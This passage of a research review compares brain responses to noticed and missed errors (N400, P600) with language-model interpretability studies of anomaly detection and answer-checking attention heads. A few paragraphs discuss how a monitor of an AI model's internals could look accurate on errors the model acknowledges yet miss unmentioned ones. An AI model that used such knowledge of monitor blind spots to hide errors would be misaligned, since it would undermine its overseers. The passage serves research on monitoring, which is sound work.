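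Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the earlier results on negation came from unnatural sentences. People normally deny only what somebody might have believed, and nobody believes that a sparrow is a vehicle. "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" corrects a plausible belief, while "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" doesn't. Thirty students rated both kinds of statement as true, at 4.52 and 4.77 on a five-point scale, but rated statements like the scuba-diving one as much more natural, at 3.90 compared with 1.93.

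Nieuwland and Kuperberg then recorded the brain responses of 24 other students, who read the sentences without having to judge whether they were true. In the natural statements, false words evoked a larger N400 than true words to the same degree with or without "not", so the students must have taken account of the "not" within about 400 milliseconds. In the unnatural statements, the true word "dangerous" evoked an N400 about as large as the false words did.

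The N400 didn't track truth in this experiment either, because a trivial truth had the same effect as a falsehood. Nieuwland and Kuperberg point out that "Bulletproof vests aren't very …" would usually continue with a word that is both true and informative, such as "comfortable" or "cheap". Expectancy could therefore explain the result, although they say trivial words may also be harder to integrate.

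Later studies have not settled when negation affects the N400. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* cites newer work that agrees with Fischler's result. *Informative Use of Negation* reports that "not" did not affect the N400 even in an experiment where people guessed the meanings of invented words, which made the negation highly informative. Nieuwland and Kuperberg had allowed for such results, noting that the nouns in Fischler's related pairs were probably more closely associated than the words in their own sentences. They also could not rule out that people sometimes process negation in two stages.

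### Moses and the Ark

If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) gives a more striking example, in which nearly 90 percent of people answered "yes" to the question "Can a man marry his widow's sister?", although a man who has a widow is dead.

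People miss the wrong word because it fits the general topic. Moses is associated with the Old Testament, and widows with marriage. People catch some of these errors and miss others, so researchers can compare the brain's responses to reported and unreported anomalies of the same kind.

Bohan recorded the brain responses of 27 people who each read 220 two-sentence stories. Ninety of the stories contained a subtle anomaly. In one, lorry drivers are in a pay dispute with their employer, and the government, rather than the union, rejects the final pay offer. Another 40 contained an obvious anomaly, such as someone washing the floors with a bucket of mud. The readers pressed a button as soon as something made no sense, then explained the problem aloud. A questionnaire afterwards confirmed that they knew enough to spot the subtle anomalies. They caught 73 percent of the subtle anomalies and 98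 percent of the obvious ones.

The table gives the average voltage, in microvolts, at electrodes along the midline of the scalp.

| Critical word | 300–500 ms | 500–900 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Obvious anomaly | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| Subtle anomaly, noticed | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Subtle anomaly, missed | 3.2 | 5.0 |

Obvious anomalies evoked an N400 and then a late positive wave. Subtle anomalies that people noticed evoked the late wave without a larger N400. People can therefore notice and explain an error without the larger N400 that researchers usually associate with senseless words. Anomalies that people missed evoked no late positive wave.

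In the N400 window, the voltage for missed anomalies was 1.6 microvolts lower than for normal words, a difference that came close to statistical significance. Bohan took this as some evidence of unconscious processing, but called the effect weak and said it needed replication. The difference could also have come from the way the trials were sorted. People were probably inattentive more often during stories in which they missed an anomaly than during normal stories, and inattention alone might lower the voltage.

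Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011) reached a firmer conclusion in *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*. They used anomalies such as "After an air crash, where should the survivors be buried?" These did not evoke a larger N400, and the study found no evidence that people unconsciously detected the ones they missed. Sanford and colleagues argue that readers who miss the anomaly don't use the part of the word's meaning that would reveal it. An earlier eye-movement study by two of the same researchers, Bohan and Anthony Sanford's *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness* (2008), supports this. Anomalies disrupted reading only when people reported them.

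The missing N400 may be specific to English. In *Cross-linguistic variation in the neurophysiological response to semantic processing*, Tune, Schlesewsky and colleagues (2014) played similar sentences to German speakers. Anomalies that the listeners noticed evoked both an N400 and a late positive wave, compared with both normal sentences and anomalies they missed. The N400 effect recurred in a second German experiment, and a matching experiment in English confirmed the difference between the languages. The same error can therefore evoke different responses in people who notice it equally well. Tune and colleagues attribute the difference to how much weight speakers of each language give by default to the incoming words and to their expectations.

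### Missing a suitcase for a moment

The story in which a woman talks to a suitcase may involve a much shorter lapse. Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2005), in *Testing the limits of the semantic illusion phenomenon*, attribute the missing N400 to "temporary semantic change deafness". They mean that people did not register at first that the suitcase had replaced the tourist, but noticed a fraction of a second later.

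This interpretation assumes that people who register an anomaly at once will show a larger N400. On the Retrieval-Integration account, there was no lapse, and the N400 stayed small only because the word was easy to retrieve. Both interpretations predict the same brain responses, so recording the N400 again would not decide between them. An independent measure of what people knew 400 milliseconds after the word might help decide, but a button press usually comes too late to provide one.

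### Errors during an attentional blink

Researchers can also cause people to miss things. When two targets appear in quick succession, people often fail to report the second, an effect called the attentional blink. Bohan describes a 1998 paper in which Edward Vogel, Steven Luck and Kimron Shapiro used this effect, showing people pairs of words in a rapid stream of random consonants. Some pairs were related, such as "doctor" and "nurse", and others were not, such as "doctor" and "chicken". An unrelated second word evoked an N400 effect even when it appeared during the blink, when people could not reliably report it.

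The brain must therefore have processed the word's meaning far enough to distinguish a chicken from a nurse. That isn't detecting an error, since the word "chicken" in a list is neither false nor senseless. The result shows that association can affect the N400 without a report, but not that the brain can compare a whole statement with stored knowledge in the same circumstances. The missed anomalies in Bohan's and Sanford's experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

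*The Human Brain Processes Syntax in the Absence of Conscious Awareness* (Batterink and Neville, 2013) provides a closer test, using grammatical errors. People saw sentences such as "We drank Lisa's by brandy the fire in the lobby", one word every 300 milliseconds. Each sentence came with a tone, which sounded either 200 milliseconds before the misplaced word ("by") or well after it. People had to identify the tone's pitch as quickly as possible and, after the sentence ended, judge whether the sentence was grammatical.

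The 24 people in the analysis caught 89 percent of the errors when the tone came late, but only 51 percent when it came just before the error. The errors they missed still slowed them down. They took 712 milliseconds to identify a tone that preceded a missed error, compared with 678 milliseconds when it preceded the same word in a correct sentence, even though they judged both kinds of sentence to be grammatical.

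Missed errors also evoked an early negative wave, strongest at the left front of the head, between 100 and 400 milliseconds. Researchers had already linked this wave, which is distinct from the N400, to grammatical errors. It measured −1.7 microvolts for missed errors and −0.94 for errors that people caught despite the early tone, a difference that was not quite significant. Only caught errors were followed by a late positive wave, which measured 1.5 microvolts at the back of the head. After missed errors, the voltage at the front of the head became negative again.

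Batterink and Neville conclude that the brain responds automatically to grammatical errors, and that the late positive wave reflects a separate process that requires awareness. The slower responses to the tone make this more convincing because they don't depend on interpreting a brain wave.

The brain recordings are less clear-cut. The word before "by" was "Lisa's" in the faulty sentence and "brandy" in the correct one, and small voltage differences appeared before "by" could have had any effect. The tone also evoked a large response, which may have reduced the late positive wave. Even for errors that people caught, the wave was only about half as large as when the tone came late. And because people judged each sentence after it had ended, some may have briefly noticed an error but forgotten it before they could report it.

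### People checking an AI's descriptions of pictures

Like the mistake about Moses, mistakes by AI systems can be hard to notice because they are fluent and fit the topic. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain responses of 27 people who were looking for such mistakes, which AI researchers call hallucinations. They chose one accurate sentence and one hallucinated sentence for each of 60 pictures from descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that takes in pictures as well as text. The hallucinations included objects that weren't in the picture and wrong counts.

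In each of 120 trials, people looked at a picture for six seconds, read a sentence shown one word every 750 milliseconds, and judged whether it matched the picture. They were right 84 percent of the time.

Hallucinated words that people caught evoked different brain responses from accurate words in every time window that Zhu and colleagues examined. The difference was significant in two of seven scalp regions between 280 and 550 milliseconds, and in six between 550 and 750 milliseconds. Responses to hallucinated words that people missed did not differ significantly from responses to accurate words in any region or time window.

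Zhu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the recordings to tell hallucinated words from accurate ones. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hallucinated word higher than a randomly chosen accurate one. Guessing gives 0.5. For hallucinations that people caught, the best classifier reached 0.94 when trained and tested on the same person, and 0.86 when tested on someone new. For hallucinations that people missed, the best scores were 0.53 and 0.52.

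Zhu and colleagues did not show that the brain registers hallucinations that people miss. If it did, its response to missed hallucinations should have differed from its response to accurate words, and they found no such difference. They suggest that people may "subconsciously register semantic conflict" even when they misjudge a sentence, because caught and missed hallucinations did not differ significantly in the N400 window. But that comparison fell only just short of significance in five of the seven regions.

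The study isn't good evidence that missed hallucinations leave no trace, either. The accuracy figures for each type of hallucination imply that the average person missed only about seven hallucinations. With as much background activity as in Luck's example, an average of seven trials would fluctuate by about 7.6 microvolts, more than twice as much as an average of 40. Zhu and colleagues calculate that they would probably have detected a medium-to-large effect. But they measured effects relative to the variation between people, which noisy averages increase, so a real difference of a microvolt or so could count as a small effect.

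The results for caught hallucinations also have a weakness, because the hallucinated and accurate words came from different sentences and may have differed in more than accuracy. The voltages for the two kinds of word differed between 50 and 120 milliseconds after the word appeared, which is very early for someone to have compared its meaning with a remembered picture.

### Neither response is a complete detector

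A larger N400 is neither necessary nor sufficient for someone to notice an error. English speakers can object to burying survivors without a larger N400, and "chicken" can evoke one in people who can't report the word. A larger N400 also isn't a reliable sign that a statement is false, as the examples of sparrows and bulletproof vests show.

The late positive wave follows people's reports more closely. In Bohan's experiment and in Batterink and Neville's, it appeared after errors people noticed but not after ones they missed, and Zhu's late window gave a similar result. That makes it look like a better detector, but if it appears only when someone has noticed an error, an overseer could learn nearly as much by asking them. The wave may also be a reaction to noticing an error rather than something that contributes to it, as the view of the P600 as a P3 implies. People in all three experiments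 were looking for errors, and since the reader's task affects the P600, the wave might follow awareness less closely in ordinary reading.

Brain responses that occur without a report would be more valuable to an overseer, because they could reveal what the report leaves out. The early wave after a missed grammatical error is the best candidate for such a response in these experiments. But there is much less evidence of an early response to missed errors of meaning, which matter most in a fluent but false answer.

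Language models can also respond to something without reporting it, as Qwen-32B did with injected concepts. A monitor for such a model could easily repeat the pattern in Zhu's results. If researchers tested it only on errors that the model acknowledged, it might score 0.94 and still do no better than chance on errors that the model didn't mention.

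## Do language models register semantic anomalies in separate stages?

Language models seem to register different kinds of anomaly at different depths, but experiments have not yet separated an N400-like stage from a P600-like one. Most of these experiments measure how well a probe can detect an anomaly at each layer, and a single gradual process could produce steady improvement from layer to layer. There is better evidence for a split between a model's output probabilities, which word associations easily skew, and some of its internal activity, which still distinguishes possible events from impossible ones.

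### Baking sunlight

*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) looks for an N400 in Phi-2, a 32-layer model with 2.7 billion parameters. The paper uses 1,520 sentences built on the template "The [subject] [location] [verb] [object]". Half end sensibly ("The baker near the school bakes bread") and half do not ("The baker near the school bakes sunlight").

They averaged all of each layer's activity across the whole sentence into a single number. They then trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of sentence using only that number. Adding other summaries, such as the median and the variance, did not reliably help.

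Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a senseless sentence above a sensible one. If it scores two senseless sentences at 0.9 and 0.4 and two sensible ones at 0.6 and 0.2, the senseless sentence scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. In Phi-2, the AUC was reliably above the chance level of 0.5 only in layers 18 to 30, and it peaked at 0.723 at layer 22. They compare this late onset with theories in which readers analyse a sentence's grammar before its meaning.

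The result is only weak evidence that Phi-2 doesn't respond to the anomaly before layer 18, because a single average discards nearly all the information in a layer. Phi-2 processes text from left to right, so its activity over the words "The baker near the school bakes" is identical in both versions, and this activity makes up most of the average. A probe with access to all the activity at the last word might succeed many layers earlier.

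A second analysis in the same paper hints at this. The participation ratio estimates how many independent directions a layer's activity varies in:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one direction. If the activity varies equally in ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if nearly all the variation is in one direction, it is close to 1. In the first six layers, the ratio was higher for senseless sentences, by up to 1.9 at layer 5. The difference disappeared by layer 12 and then reversed slightly. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that the model first spreads its activity out and then settles on an interpretation, and liken this to an N400 followed by a P600.

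But the two sets of sentences already differed at layer 5, well before the probe could tell them apart, and the cause may only have been vocabulary. The senseless endings included words like "sunlight" and "gravity", while the sensible ones included words like "bread" and "murals", and a more varied set of nouns would produce more varied activity from the start. Vocabulary could also have helped the probe if the same nouns appeared in its training and test sentences, a risk that Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou acknowledge. The anomaly was also always the last word, another regularity the model could use.

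This design couldn't reveal two stages even with a better probe. It has only one kind of anomaly, so there is no second response to separate from the first. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also didn't alter the model's activity to test whether the signal affects anything else.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, reduced the vocabulary problem in a small experiment on the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B. Lee wrote 17 families of five sentences. In one family, the contradictory sentence describes an object as both completely red and not red, while the coherent version makes it red on one side only. Lee trained each probe on all the activity at the position just before the model's answer, and tested it only on families left out of its training. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for coherent and incoherent sentences, rose from 0.50 at the input to 0.69 at layer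 12 and 0.79 at layer 18. Classifiers that used only the sentence's length or wording reached at most 0.54.

Accuracy rose gradually in Gemma, so Phi-2's signal may also build up gradually, with the single average showing only the later part. Such an average could also easily reflect the overall size of the activity instead of meaning. Lee found that at layer 12, one direction accounted for 92 percent of the variation in Gemma's activity and tracked the activity's overall size almost perfectly.

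Lee also asked Gemma to label each sentence as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined. It called 58 of the 85 sentences paradoxes, including half of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent sentences. Lee suggests that the model represents a broad "disturbance" more readily than the specific problem. This conclusion is tentative because it comes from one model and a few families. Every coherent sentence was a control, so the probe may have learned something about how Lee wrote controls.

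### Different anomalies at different depths

To find separate stages, researchers have to compare at least two kinds of anomaly. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, did this with three 12-layer models. They recorded each layer's activity on 1,000 ordinary sentences and fitted a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to it. They could then measure how unusual the activity y was at any word in a new sentence:

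G = −log p(y | μ, Σ)

Here μ is the average activity and Σ describes how the activity values vary together. G is a kind of surprisal for the model's internal activity rather than for the word itself. In the lowest layers, G mostly reflected how rare the word was.

Li and colleagues applied the measure to 12 sets of sentence pairs, many from psycholinguistic experiments. In RoBERTa, the model that performed best, grammatical errors ("The cats won't eating the food") raised G in earlier layers than semantic anomalies did ("The cats won't bake the food"). Implausible events, such as a customer serving a waitress, didn't raise G at any intermediate layer, although the model's final predictions were about as accurate for these as for the other anomalies. Li and colleagues conclude that models use separate mechanisms for different types of anomaly.

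If so, the mechanisms come in the opposite order to the N400 and the P600. In people, the N400 to "bake" comes earlier than the P600 to "eating" would, whereas RoBERTa's activity became unusual for "eating" first. The brain also has earlier responses to grammar, such as the one Batterink and Neville found, so the comparison depends on which responses one chooses. Unlike a reader, RoBERTa processes the words on both sides of the anomaly at once. A model could also represent an implausible event without unusual activity, so G may have missed information that a probe would find.

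*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) provides cleaner evidence that grammar and plausibility are partly separate. Probes trained to recognise grammatical errors in plausible sentences lost an average of only 1.06 percentage points of accuracy when tested on implausible ones, so plausibility has little effect on what they detect. But the N400 and the P600 can both follow anomalies of meaning, so separating grammar from plausibility in a model doesn't separate the counterparts of these two brain responses.

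*LLMs Electrified* comes closer to doing so. It uses a German ERP study in which the N400 depended on both association and expectancy, while the P600 depended only on expectancy. It compares the model with the brain through representational similarity analysis. For every pair of items, researchers calculate how similar the model's two patterns of activity are and how similar the two brain responses are. The two sets of similarities correlate if pairs that are more alike in the model also tend to be more alike in the brain, so researchers don't have to match individual numbers in the model with individual electrodes.

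Earlier layers corresponded more closely to association, and deeper layers to expectancy. The N400 results fit this pattern, since the model's early and middle layers correlated more strongly with the N400 than with the P600. But the correlations with both responses kept rising in the deeper layers.

The results suggest that association and expectancy emerge at partly different depths in the model. *LLMs Electrified* interprets this as consistent with Retrieval-Integration. However, a single process that took in more of the context at each layer would produce the same pattern, because association requires only a few related words while expectancy depends on the whole sentence. The results don't yet dissociate an N400-like stage from a P600-like one. That would require, for example, some layers that matched the P600 but not the N400, or an intervention that removed one match and left the other.

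Another approach, which Rabovsky and colleagues used with a small network, models the N400 as how much a word changes the network's internal state. *Meaning in brains and machines* extends this approach to natural sentences and a large language model. The changes matched several N400 effects but not all of them, so this measure doesn't fully capture even the N400, the first of the two brain responses.

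### When the voice doesn't fit the words

"The first time I got pregnant I had a hard time" is anomalous when a man says it. In an earlier ERP experiment, Hanlin Wu and Zhenguang Cai used 80 Mandarin sentences to compare such biological mismatches with social ones, such as a man saying that he is going to get a manicure. Sixty people heard the sentences in synthetic voices. Social mismatches evoked an N400 and biological ones a P600. Wu and Cai suggest that listeners can make sense of a man getting a manicure with some effort, but treat a pregnant man as a probable error and try to correct it.

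Wu, Duan and Cai (2025), in *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models*, played the same sentences to two models that accept speech, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox 0.5. They stopped each recording at the critical word and measured its surprisal. After they controlled for the word's surprisal in written text, Qwen2-Audio's surprisal was 0.41 bits higher when the voice didn't fit, with no reliable difference between social and biological mismatches. Qwen2-Audio's surprisal predicted the N400 but not the P600. The voice did not reliably affect Ultravox's surprisal, which did not reliably predict either response.

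Wu and colleagues suggest that the models have no counterpart to the P600 because they process their input in a single pass and can't go back to reanalyse it. But the experiment measured only the models' outputs, which can't show what happened in the layers below. A single pass also leaves some room to recheck a word, since later layers can compare the results of earlier ones, and the model can attend to the word again from later positions.

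It is also uncertain whether the two kinds of mismatch affect Qwen2-Audio's surprisal similarly. The estimated difference between their effects was 0.20 bits, with a standard error of 0.38, so the true difference could be as large as the overall effect.

### Impossible or merely improbable?

Chilling a drink with snow is unusual, but chilling one with fire is impossible. A compatibility check would have to distinguish the two, because flagging every unusual event would raise too many false alarms.

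Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether output probabilities reflect this distinction. They tested 35 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, on sentences from earlier research on human readers. For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …" could end with "doctor", the unusual but possible "patient" or "guest", or the impossible "medication" or "stamp". A model was correct if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one.

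The models did fairly well when the possible ending was typical, as with "doctor" and "stamp". But when the choice was between "guest", which is possible but unrelated to disease, and "medication", which is impossible but related, every model performed at or below chance. On average, the models chose the impossible sentence more than half the time in both English and Mandarin.

Michaelov and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters throughout their training, and none did better than chance on this comparison. These models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the largest ones, especially since Jacobs and Grobol found that larger models depend less on which words tend to occur together. The test also covered only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do.

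*Shades of Zero* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Surprisal did separate probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. Inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink with yesterday, make no sense in any world. The two results are compatible because *Shades of Zero* did not compare a related but impossible word with an unrelated but possible one.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the same four categories inside models. They took pairs of sentences that differed in category, recorded the activity at the final full stop of each, and subtracted one pattern from the other. Averaging these differences over many pairs gave a direction:

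v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ is, for example, the activity for the probable sentence and r₋ is the activity for the impossible one. To classify a new pair, they calculated r · v, which measures how far each sentence's activity lies along the direction v, and labelled the sentence with the higher value as probable.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions matched or outperformed output probability for every pair of categories tested. They also reliably identified the possible sentence when word association was misleading. In such cases, output probabilities systematically favoured impossible sentences, such as scientific research being "funded by the microscope", over possible ones, such as it being "funded by the traveler".

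Lepori and colleagues then used the directions to predict what proportion of people would call an event possible. Their examples from Gemma-2-9B show how much information the output probability can miss:

| "Someone is about to …" | People who said "possible" | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
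| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

This resembles the result from the stories about opening a menu after leaving a restaurant, where association kept the N400 small while the P600 reflected the implausibility. In the models, association skews the output probability, while the internal direction still reflects whether the event is possible. But the output is a prediction of what people write, not an earlier stage of anomaly detection, and a related word can be a good guess even when it turns out to make no sense.

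The results across layers provide less support for separate stages. From shallow to deep layers, the models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The same order appeared as models grew larger and as training progressed. Easier distinctions probably need less computation, so one gradually improving estimate could produce all four steps.

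Lepori and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that the directions can affect what a model writes. They added the directions, at five times their normal strength, to the activity of two small models. Gemma-2-2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with words like "spoon". With the direction for impossible events added, its continuations included "new song" and "snake". Some altered outputs also contained stray web-page code, so the intervention may have partly disrupted the model in general. A comparison with equally strong random directions would help rule this out. Even then, the experiment would show only that the direction can influence what the model writes, not whether the model uses it to check what it reads.

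### Do deeper layers correspond to later moments in the brain?

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou treat the model as a "transparent, time-unfolding cortex", in which deeper layers correspond to later moments. Without an assumption like this, a signal at layer 22 has no obvious connection to a brain response at 400 milliseconds.

Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain*, provide strong evidence that language models and the brain process language in the same order. They used magnetic brain recordings from three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. For nine layers of each model, they found the time after a word at which brain activity best predicted the layer's activity. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. Two of these models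 were not transformers, so the order doesn't depend on the transformer design. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, which used electrodes placed directly on the brain, also reports that deeper layers correspond to later brain activity.

A correlation of 0.99 doesn't measure how far apart in time the matches are, though. If the best match moved evenly from 380 milliseconds for the shallowest layer to 460 for the deepest, the correlation would be perfect, even though every layer's best match would fall within the usual N400 window.

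Other research has found a weaker connection, or none. In *Comparing LLM layerwise activation with EEG dynamics during language comprehension with RSA*, Brennan, Figueiredo and Mora (2024) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with EEG from 33 people. The two were similar from 200 to more than 800 milliseconds after a word, but there was little evidence that earlier layers better matched earlier responses. The model's size may explain this. Raugel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 in the largest Pythia model, but the smallest model's correlation of 0.44 was not significant. The correlation also rose from 0.19 to 0.93 when they gave a Llama model 1,000 words of context instead of one.

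Even if the order is real, it doesn't tie a particular layer to a particular response. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, converted each layer's activity directly into word probabilities and calculated surprisal from those. Surprisal from earlier layers generally best predicted how long people looked at a word, while surprisal from later layers better predicted slower measures such as the N400. *Exploring Similarity between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* (2025) also links the N400 to middle-to-high layers.

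But the layers that best predicted the N400 varied widely between datasets. In one set of recordings from Frank's group, the first fifth of the layers predicted it best with one method of converting activity into probabilities, and the last fifth did with another. If the choice of method can change the result this much, the layer where a signal peaks is poor evidence of what the signal is.

A shared order also doesn't imply a shared mechanism. Almost any system that builds complex interpretations out of simple information will have the simple information first. Raugel and colleagues can point out that untrained models don't show the order, and that models which take in words from both directions show it much less. The match is therefore likely to depend on what a model has learned and how it takes in text, but these controls don't make it likely that the model and the brain carry out the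 same operations. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that researchers don't yet understand the stages of language processing in the brain well enough to know what a successful match would look like. Audiobooks also contain few anomalies, so a match during ordinary listening is little evidence about the N400 or P600 response to an error.

Researchers can compare processing in models and people without treating a model's layers as units of time. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, measured how a model's preference between a right answer and a tempting wrong one changed across its layers. For example, the model had to choose between Springfield and Chicago as the capital of Illinois. Including these changes improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times over using the model's final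 output alone.

On the questions about capitals that had a tempting wrong answer, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B on average ranked the wrong answer above the right one in its middle layers, then reversed the order. GPT-2 ranked the wrong answer higher throughout, and the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, ranked the right one higher throughout. This suggests that a sequence of stages found in a small model like Phi-2 might not exist in a much larger one, although the questions didn't test anomaly detection.

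The sequence of words could also stand in for time in a language model. Kuribayashi and colleagues note that readers' eyes typically move to the next word after about 200 milliseconds, before the N400 peaks. By the time a P600 begins, a reader may be a word or two past the anomaly. The P600's counterpart in a model could therefore occur at the words after the anomaly instead of in deeper layers at the anomaly itself. To test this, researchers would need sentences that continue after the anomaly, unlike the ones about bakers and sunlight.

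## How do models check whether a stated answer is correct?

Language models seem to check some stated answers by matching them against the question or the rest of the text, without first working out the right answer. Researchers have traced these checks to particular attention heads, mostly in small models. A wrong answer can pass such a check if it matches the wrong thing, even when the model could have produced the right answer.

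### A yellow banana and a red one

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, answers "Yes" to the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" If "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report that the model seemed to check directly whether the colour and the fruit matched. They had expected it to retrieve the colour of bananas first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

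They traced the computation by splitting the residual stream into features, directions that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, and working backwards from the answer. "Yes" depended on features for correct answers, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" depended on features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements.

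Both routes led back to features at "banana", which was puzzling because the colour comes later and can't affect the model's activity there. The difference was in which attention heads carried this activity forward to the colour word. One set, the concordance heads, carried it in the yellow prompt, and another set, the discordance heads, did so in the red prompt.

Kamath and colleagues then examined why each set attended to "banana". Suppose the stream at the colour word is a sum of features fₘ with strengths aₘ, and the stream at "banana" is a sum of features gₙ with strengths bₙ. The head's attention score for that pair of positions is then

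score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ · bₙ · (fₘᵀ W_QK gₙ) + remainder

W_QK contains the weights of the head's QK circuit, and the remainder covers what the features leave out. Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features to the score. Pairs of yellow and banana features raised the score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads. Pairs of red and banana features did the reverse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "yellow" gives "banana" a score of 3 in a concordance head and −3 in a discordance head, and that the only other position each head can attend to has a score of 0. The concordance head then puts e³/(e³ + 1), or 95 percent, of its attention on "banana", and the discordance head puts 5 percent there. With "red", the two percentages swap.

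The heads' OV circuits turn what they find at "banana" into different features, and these lead to the answer:

| | "… is yellow?" | "… is red?" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to "banana" | Concordance | Discordance |
| Feature they write | Plausible properties of things | Discordant statements |
| Features that follow | Correct answer | False statements about equalities |
| Answer | Yes | No |

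This looks like a compatibility check, in which the model's knowledge about bananas affects where a head attends. But "yellow" is also more closely associated with "banana" than "red" is, so these two prompts can't show whether the heads respond to truth or only to association.

### Changing the answer without changing the text

To test this account, Kamath and colleagues kept the yellow prompt but weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one in the input to the heads' QK circuits at the colour word. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed to "No". In other tests, scaling up the output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to change the answer, and combining several heads had a stronger effect.

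Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of an answer, and that the model accepts the answer only if all of them find a match. People can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 because it is far too large, without working out the product. This is a reasonable guess, but the strengths needed could also differ because some heads normally have larger outputs than others, or because the model leans towards "No".

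A multiple-choice question provides more evidence that the model uses its correctness features. When Haiku chose 1945 as the year World War II ended, some attention heads attended to the option that carried a "correct answer" feature. Kamath and colleagues could change the model's choice by weakening that feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one. They could not fully trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

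### Checking a sum without adding

The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", the concordance heads attended more to the second number when it was 5, and the discordance heads attended more to it when it was 6. This is harder to explain by association, since "23" isn't obviously more closely connected to "5" than to "6".

Kamath and colleagues found that the stream at "23" contained features for numbers separated by an interval of 5. These features matched the "5" in the first prompt and conflicted with the "6" in the second. The model had apparently represented the gap between 18 and 23, and the heads compared that gap with the number in the question. The researchers again found no clear sign that the model first computed the sum (23 in one case and 24 in the other) and then compared it with the stated answer.

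Recognising the gap is a kind of calculation, so the model may still compute something before it compares. But it doesn't compute the answer it would have given if asked for the sum, so knowing how a model adds may not reveal how it checks addition.

### Two wrong numbers that agree

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied this separation in four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short word problem and a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The model had to complete a statement about whether the solution was valid. Every problem required adding two single-digit numbers with a two-digit sum. In the faulty versions, either the result of the equation or the final answer was wrong.

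A model counted as correct on a pair of prompts only if it accepted the sound solution and rejected the faulty one. On average, Qwen-2.5-1.5B was correct on about 60 percent of pairs, while its math version was correct on about 99 percent. The other two models, from the Llama and Phi families, scored between 86 and 90 percent.

Bertolazzi and colleagues searched for the components responsible using a fast approximation of activation patching that estimates the effect of each connection in the model. Between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1 percent of the total, were enough to reproduce each model's behaviour almost completely. Many of them ran through attention heads in the lower and middle layers.

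Some of these heads compared digits. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for example, the second head in layer 12 attended strongly from each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the equation's result if the two were the same. All the results and answers lay between 10 and 19, so the first digits always matched and an error could appear only in the second. Bertolazzi and colleagues call heads like this one consistency heads. They also found heads that attended more strongly when the numbers differed, much like Haiku's discordance heads.

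A check of this kind should miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," where the two numbers agree but are both wrong. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested four models on such solutions, and all four had great difficulty. Accuracy in Qwen-2.5-1.5B fell to about 12 percent because it usually labeled the faulty solution valid.

They then patched six consistency heads. While the model processed a solution with two matching errors, they replaced the heads' activity with activity from a prompt in which only the equation's result was wrong. They report that these six heads were enough to control whether the model detected the error. The heads' activity therefore affects the model's verdict rather than being only a by-product of reading two similar numbers.

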